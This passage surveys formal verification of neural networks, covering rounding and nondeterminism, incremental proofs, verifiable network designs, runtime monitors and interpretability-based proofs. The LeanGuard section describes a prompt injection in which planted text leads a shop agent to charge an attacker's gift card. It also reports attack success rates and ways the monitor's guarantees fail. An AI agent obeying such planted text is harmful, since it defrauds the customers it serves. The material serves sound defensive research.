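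The result changed when an attacker could control the weights. Murray altered a classifier of handwritten digits to make its rounding errors about a million times larger, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker still certified 9,549 images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similar classifier of small colour pictures, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. A certificate based on exact arithmetic is therefore reasonable evidence about a normally trained 32-bit network, but weak evidence about weights from an untrusted source.

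### Why a language model's answer depends on other users

Ordinary rounding differences can become visible in a language model's output because each token the model picks becomes part of its next input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

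A language model can give different outputs for the same input because the load on the server varies. When more people send requests, the server processes more of them together, and the kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. In one test, researchers multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products of numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and some results differed by more than 1,600. A common explanation for such differences is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that a language model uses to produce text normally give identical results when they run twice on identical batches.

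Like batch size, the number and version of the GPUs can change a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and final answer.

### Fixing the order

Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is practically sound if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier follows the deployment's exact order of additions, precision and rounding rules. Engineers therefore have to fix the order first, which they can do with batch-invariant kernels. These kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

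In attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, a kernel may have to add up 1,000 terms. To do this quickly, it might split them into four pieces of 250 if the GPU has room for four, or into eight pieces of 125 under a different load, which changes the order of the additions. A batch-invariant kernel always cuts after 256 terms, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 of the model's answers about Feynman were identical.

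Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The SGLang server's deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than NVIDIA's own. It also reports that a single request for deterministic output slowed every request in the batch, reducing the server's output from 931 tokens per second to 415 with 11 requests running.

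LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in groups of a fixed size. Most kernels perform operations in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, so the replay is repeatable. If a replayed token differs, the server returns to the last token that matched and continues from there. The server never had to go back for more than half of the requests. Requests that don't need deterministic output skip the replay. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on repeatable shapes, but gets them by padding the batches, so most kernels can keep their usual optimisations.

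Even with a fixed order of operations, the proof applies only to one combination of hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or another version of PyTorch may return a different value for the same multiplication. A routine library update can therefore invalidate a proof that followed the old order, even if the weights are unchanged.

### Using integers

Integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible route to practical soundness. The engineer still has to rule out saturation, which makes the order matter again. In 16-bit arithmetic that stops at 32,767, 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 gives 22,767, while 30,000 − 10,000 + 10,000 gives 30,000. Quantised networks are also harder to verify because they contain staircase functions.

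### Adding a margin for rounding

Instead of modelling one exact order, a verifier can prove a limit on the rounding error and require the network's decision to be clear enough to survive it. Murray did this for a fast kind of robustness check based on Lipschitz constants. Here the margin is the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly this margin can change, so moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most L·ε. In exact arithmetic, the decision is robust if

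```
margin at x  −  L·ε  >  0          for every other class
```

No such constant exists for the rounded network, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and subtracts two rounding allowances:

```
computed margin at x  −  L·ε  −  E1  −  E2  >  0
```

E1 covers the rounding error at x itself, and E2 covers the largest possible rounding error at any input within distance ε of x. If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the exact check passes with 0.5 to spare. The decision is still certified if E1 is 0.1 and E2 is 0.15, but not if E1 is 0.3 and E2 is 0.35.

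The allowances come from the standard bound on the error of a sum of products, which holds for any order of additions. Murray carries this bound through the network layer by layer and checks that no number can overflow. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured values to tighten the allowances.

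| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case allowances | Tightened allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour pictures) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input. Relative to the perturbation being certified, CIFAR-10 inputs are about six times as large as those of EMNIST-ByClass, so rounding uses up much more of the margin. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point.

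The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and it rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, verified almost nothing on four of five image networks when run in its own 32-bit mode.

Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The error bound is useful there only if each sum has far fewer than 2,048 products, and each sum in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072. The method covers fully connected ReLU networks but not fused or hardware-specific kernels. Murray proved the theory in Rocq for products added one after another, and relies on the textbook result for other orders. The Python program that does the checking is unverified.

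### What an edit costs

Rounding margins don't help when engineers change the weights by retraining a network, fine-tuning it on new data, pruning weights that seem unnecessary, or quantising it. Each of these creates a new function, so a proof about the old network's decisions no longer applies.

An edit to the X25519 library invalidates much less of the existing proof. If a programmer rewrites the routine that subtracts p without changing its contract, Why3 has to re-prove only that routine's goals, which originally took about 3% of the proof time for the assembly.

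Trained layers have no such contracts to contain a change. As Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, point out, edits to a program often affect a small part of it, while most updates to a network alter weights across one or more layers. Even a tiny network shows the effect. Suppose an engineer rounds the weights of the earlier two-ReLU example to the nearest quarter:

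```
before:  y = ReLU(0.9a − 0.8b) + ReLU(0.9b − 0.7a)
after:   y = ReLU(a − 0.75b)   + ReLU(b − 0.75a)
```

For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest output rises from 0.9 to 1, so a proof that y ≤ 0.9 has become a proof of something false. The property y ≤ 1 still holds, but the old argument for it fails. Linear bounds used to prove it without any splitting, and now they are too weak:

```
linear bounds:            y ≤ 0.143a + 0.143b + 0.857    ≤  1.143
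after one split:
  if a − 0.75b ≥ 0:       y ≤ 0.571a − 0.179b + 0.429    ≤  1
  if a − 0.75b < 0:       y ≤ 0.571b − 0.429a + 0.429    ≤  1
```

### Reusing the splits

This proof succeeds once the verifier splits the same ReLU that it split to find the old network's exact maximum. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, uses this kind of similarity. It records which ReLUs the verifier split for the original network and how much each split improved the bounds. For the updated network, it starts from the recorded splits but leaves out those that helped little. It calculates all the bounds again with the new weights, so poor splits can slow the proof down but can't make it wrong.

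After quantisation, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, it cut a proof from 76 seconds to under 2. Smaller changes to the weights gave larger speedups. On the image classifiers, the total time fell by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 after quantisation to 16 bits, but only 1.3 to 2.0 after quantisation to 8 bits.

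The researchers also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still faster than starting again on all five image networks, but at 10% it was slower on four of them because the old splits no longer suited the network. Even the 2% change was larger overall than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually causes, so the method suits routine updates better than retraining.

Other information from an old proof is only safe to reuse if the weights stay the same. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the verifier has found impossible. Reusing these for narrower questions about the same network, such as those covering a smaller range of inputs, made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

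A change of weights can make a previously impossible combination of active ReLUs possible. Suppose a verifier searches for inputs that give y ≥ 0.25 in the network y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). It can rule out the case where both ReLUs are active, because y is then 0. But if the weights change to those of the "before" network above, a = b = 1 makes both ReLUs active and gives y = 0.3. A verifier that reused the result from the old weights would wrongly discard this input.

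### Changes that need no new search

Sometimes the old proof has enough slack to cover a small change to the network. Ugare and colleagues derive a limit for changes to the last layer. Suppose the property requires an output to be at least 0, the proof shows that it is at least 0.5, and the vector of values entering the last layer has length at most 10. If the weights leading to that output change by a vector of length at most 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the property still holds.

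A verifier can also bound the difference between the old and new networks directly, as the tool ReluDiff does. If their outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the permitted inputs, any property that the old network met by a margin of at least 0.1 also holds for the new one. ReluDiff's comparison assumes exact arithmetic, so the bound for a deployed network must also allow for rounding error.

Engineers can also plan for changes in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with a range and verifies all the networks within those ranges at once. Any update that stays within the ranges needs no new proof. Wider ranges allow larger updates but give weaker bounds, and if the bounds are too weak, the verifier cannot prove the property. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the verifier can reuse its results for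 the earlier layers and recompute only the last. Retraining from new random weights would normally move the network far outside the ranges, so engineers would have to verify it from scratch.

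## Designing AI components that can be verified

Engineers can also plan for verification before training starts. They can train a model simpler than an ordinary network, put verified code between the network and the rest of the system, or have the network produce answers that are easy to check. If they need an ordinary network, they can try to understand its workings well enough to shorten the proof.

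### Networks made of bits

In a binarised neural network, every weight is 1 or −1 and every neuron outputs a single bit. The neuron adds its weighted inputs to a whole-number constant, then outputs 1 if the total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For example, a neuron with three one-bit inputs might test whether

```
x1 − x2 + x3 − 1  ≥  0
```

Adding 1 to both sides gives x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 2, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x1 is 1", "x2 is 0" and "x3 is 1" are true. Every neuron is a counting rule of this kind. Nothing needs rounding, so the network in the proof and the network on the chip give the same results.

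SAT solvers normally work with clauses, which are simple "or" statements. Translating the counting rules into clauses can produce millions of variables for a network of only a few hundred neurons. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead extends a SAT solver to handle the counting rules directly. It also extends a formally verified program that checks the solver's proofs.

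Their benchmark has 960 questions about whether flipping a limited number of input bits can change a network's decision. In 835 cases it can. In the other 125, the solver has to prove that no such change exists. With a limit of 500 seconds, the results for these 125 were as follows:

| Solver | Form of the network | Proved | Proof also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
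| CryptoMiniSat-BNN (new) | Counting rules | 125 | 124 |

Earlier solvers were slow even on small networks. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), checking one property of a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons took almost 11 minutes with the paper's optimisation and over 90 minutes without it.

Bits also make it possible to estimate how many inputs violate a property, which is useful when some violations are inevitable. Yang and colleagues produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions. The method guarantees that each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

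Restricting a network to single bits usually makes it less accurate. Networks of 8-bit integers lose less accuracy, but their rounding steps make proofs harder. Binarised networks are still hard to verify in the worst case because they can encode any SAT problem. Each SAT clause is a counting rule ("at least one of these is true"), which a binarised neuron can compute.

### Logic gates and decision trees

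In a logic gate network, each neuron is a gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR. The connections are random and stay fixed, while training selects one of the 16 possible gates for each neuron. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, which allows small adjustments. The finished network is an ordinary digital circuit. It classifies an input by counting how many of each class's output gates return 1 and choosing the class with the highest count.

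Such a circuit is easy to translate for a SAT solver. The gate c = a AND b, for instance, becomes three clauses:

```
(not c or a)   and   (not c or b)   and   (c or not a or not b)
```

No two-input gate needs more than four clauses, so 900 gates need at most 3,600.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on records about people, such as census data for predicting income. They wanted to prove that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity never changes a decision the network makes with confidence above a set threshold. Confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that return 1. A solver compares two copies of the circuit, and the proof covers every possible person, unlike a proof of local robustness.

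For each network, the team searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which the property holds. The search finished within eight hours for all networks on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, it timed out for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has 16 features per person, while the others have seven to nine.

The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on these tasks. The largest reached about 83% on one of the income datasets. Ordinary networks of similar accuracy were much harder to verify. Kresse and colleagues cite work by Biswas and Rajan in which a direct translation for a solver succeeded for only one network, even with a three-day limit.

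Some of the proofs were empty, however. When the team let each numerical feature move by four or five steps in a robustness test on the income data, the solver found a confidence threshold that no input reaches. "Every decision above this confidence is robust" is then true only because no such decisions exist. An engineer should therefore check that some input satisfies the precondition.

The loss of accuracy is clearer on images. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reports 99.38% accuracy on handwritten digits with 251,000 Boolean operations, but only 72.56% on CIFAR-10, where good ordinary networks exceed 95%. Adding gates can help. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) presents a design with layers of 12,000 or 128,000 gates whose accuracy keeps rising with depth. But even the digit classifier is about 280 times as large as the biggest circuits that Kresse and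 colleagues verified, so similar solving times are unlikely.

A decision tree is even easier to verify. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends in an answer. A verifier can check each path separately, so a tree with 1,000 answers needs 1,000 short checks. The graphs in which Boniol and colleagues stored the ACAS Xu advisories are closely related to decision trees. Engineers often add up the outputs of many trees for better accuracy, but this again multiplies the number of cases. A hundred trees with ten answers each have up to 10^100 combinations.

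Training can also build a network out of parts with known purposes. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) assembles ReLU networks from small groups of neurons that each compute one logic gate. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes x1 AND x2 when both inputs are 0 or 1. These gates supply the intermediate assertions that ordinary training doesn't, but only for inputs of 0 and 1. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, the same expression gives 0.8, which is neither true nor false. Proving that the network matches its circuit also doesn't prove that the circuit gives the right answer on inputs outside the training data.

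### Guarding a network with a monitor

Another option is to leave the network unrestricted and verify the code that decides whether to use its output. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that doesn't have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also switch back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only needs to be a simple, verified way of maintaining or recovering safety, so it doesn't have to do the network's job.

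The proof then covers the monitor and the safe controller, and it survives any change to the weights. In the cruise-control example, the monitor can test the condition that Teuber and colleagues derived from physics. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, it would treat two possible outputs of the network as follows:

```
a = −30:    gap 2.65    needed to stop 2.42     accept
a = −20:    gap 2.60    needed to stop 2.645    reject and brake fully
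```

A monitor of this kind is what eliminated the crashes of Prebet and colleagues' first highway network.

This protection depends on three conditions. The monitor must be able to determine from the output and the sensor readings whether an action is safe. The fallback must be safe in every state in which the monitor might switch to it. And there must be enough time to switch. In the example, full braking leaves 1.875 of the gap to spare. Travelling that distance at a speed of 25 takes only 0.075 seconds, so a longer unplanned delay causes a crash even if the monitor makes the right decision.

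A monitor can also guard against too few kinds of failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that safety filters for self-driving cars mainly check individual manoeuvres for dangers such as collisions. A car could pass every check and still be unable to reach its destination with the energy or time it has left.

### A verified monitor for AI agents

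Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as changing an order or making a payment. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each call against a policy written in Lean. In one example, a shop's agent is handling an exchange when it reads text planted by an attacker. The text leads it to try to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account.

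A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no information is missing or malformed. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The LeanGuard team proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the policy's formal meaning. Lean checks this proof once, when someone builds the policy, so calls need no new proof.

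Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on the benchmarks τ²-bench, which contains customer-service tasks, and DTap, which contains attempts to manipulate agents. With LeanGuard, the agents also received an explanation of each blocked call.

| Result | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
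| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The small drop on τ²-bench could be due to chance. The large drop on DTap came from a policy that let agents read data but not change it, which also blocked most legitimate work. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

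The guarantee doesn't cover harm in the text an agent writes. LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it can't block a false diagnosis in a reply to a patient. Attacks through the text of a reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. The first condition for a monitor doesn't hold because nobody has a formal test for harmful text.

The guarantee also holds only if every important call passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate information. In the τ²-bench tests, another language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes produced false confirmations. LeanGuard's fallback is to refuse the call, which is harmless for a refund but may be harmful in a hospital. In DTap's medical tasks, the policy blocked patient registration.

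### Answers that come with evidence

A monitor can check a learned component's answer more easily if the component also supplies evidence for it. Suppose a learned program sorts a list and also reports which input position each output value came from. A checker only has to confirm that the values are in ascending order, that the positions are all different, and that each value matches the input at its position. The faulty program that turned (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4) would fail this check, because only one position in the input holds a 2. The checker is a few lines of ordinary code, so an engineer can verify it deductively without having to verify the sorter.

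*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) gives two conditions for this approach: the checker must be much simpler than the program that produces the answer, and it must provide strong guarantees. Both matter for SAT solvers, which are complex. Yang and colleagues' proof checker exposed a mistake in their own solver while they were developing the checker. The solver sometimes reversed a counting rule without updating its record of which values to watch, and then drew wrong conclusions. They report that this fault would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

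Checking takes time, which can cancel out the advantage of a faster component. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares a specialised SAT solver with a standard tool for proving circuits equivalent. With checking turned on, the specialised solver lost its speed advantage on the 72 original pairs of circuits but kept it on 32 new ones.

LeanGuard's developers used the same division of labour to repair blocked calls. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, a request to spend 70 breaks the policy, but a search can propose 40 instead. Lean accepts a proposal only if there is a proof that the policy allows it. The search found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 calls that the team considered repairable in this way, usually in about 2 milliseconds. The team ran the search on recorded calls, so the agents never received these repairs.

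A second network can supply a function meant to prove that a controller is safe. The function has to satisfy certain conditions throughout the controller's range of states, and verifying that it does is as hard as verifying other properties of networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore checks the conditions while the system is running. This takes less computation than covering every state in advance, but a violation may be found only during operation, so the system still needs a fallback.

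Many answers, such as a classifier's verdict that a picture contains no pedestrian, have no evidence that a simple program could check. For language models, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers 22 types of certificate that Lean can check, but they cover only the fixed calculations between a model's output and the final decision, so the output itself can still be wrong.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

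Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a trained network compute. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such an explanation to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, and the average across the 151 networks was 99.92%. But each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

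The attention step gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so a 12 gets about 12 times the weight of a 10. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest one dominates.

Because attention calculates a weighted average, the team could prove that a network handles a complicated input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. These contain at most three different numbers. This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about four million. The resulting bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't rule out a mistake. Other proofs use more of the explanation and consider only two numbers at a time:

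| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Up to three different numbers at a time | About 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | About 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with two parts of the network simplified | About 2^21 | 61.0% |

A proof can recover some of the lost accuracy by bounding related quantities together. Suppose f is 0 and g is 10 in one case, and f is 10 and g is 0 in the other. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. The proof that considers two numbers at a time would have guaranteed only 34.9% if it had bounded related quantities separately.

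### Why small unexplained errors matter

No explanation accounts for every weight exactly. In these transformers, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the attention scores. The remainder hardly affects the network's answers, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract up to 0.01 at random, their total is usually below 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

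The problem gets worse when errors pass through several calculations. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

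Later work has extended the method to networks with ReLUs. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier explanations of networks that add numbers on a clock face treated the ReLU layer as a black box. The paper explains the layer as approximating an integral. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

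Wu and colleagues also tried to build proofs from two earlier, conflicting explanations of the same networks, but neither gave a useful bound. Their verifier gives a valid bound even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation can only weaken the bound. Compact proofs are therefore a good test of an explanation, even where they are too weak to certify a network.

### Compact proofs for language models

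People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate the process in principle. A crosscoder is a separate model that describes the activity in many layers of a network using one shared list of features. The proof compares this description with the real activity, layer by layer:

```
error after a layer  ≤  K × (error before it)  +  new error in the layer
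```

K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If every K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. The method gives useful bounds for single layers of a story-writing model with 33 million weights, but not yet for a whole model. Much of the error each layer adds comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the network about 20% less accurate.

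In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt part of a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, to make it easier to verify. This part chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani replaced functions that solvers handle badly, removed the normalisation steps, and used a short program in place of the attention to the opening mark. A solver then proved that this part of the model chooses correctly on 1,280 prompts, and that small changes to its final internal values don't alter the choice. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

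The changes raised the model's loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206. The proof covers only those prompts and that choice of mark, and it applies to the rebuilt model rather than the original. A very similar task can be much harder. Somani found an exact solution for choosing the right closing bracket only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads. Further training can also undermine the design. In a smaller model, this training restored performance by sending information around the inserted program, so Somani froze every weight outside the program in the large model.

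*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input and proves that it also operates on all sufficiently similar inputs. The method works for pretrained transformers, but each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, as with local robustness.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of their worst-case effect. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method of this kind that estimates a network's average output without running it on sample inputs. The method is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random, untrained weights. It could eventually help engineers estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests, but an estimate can't rule out a particular failure as a proof can.
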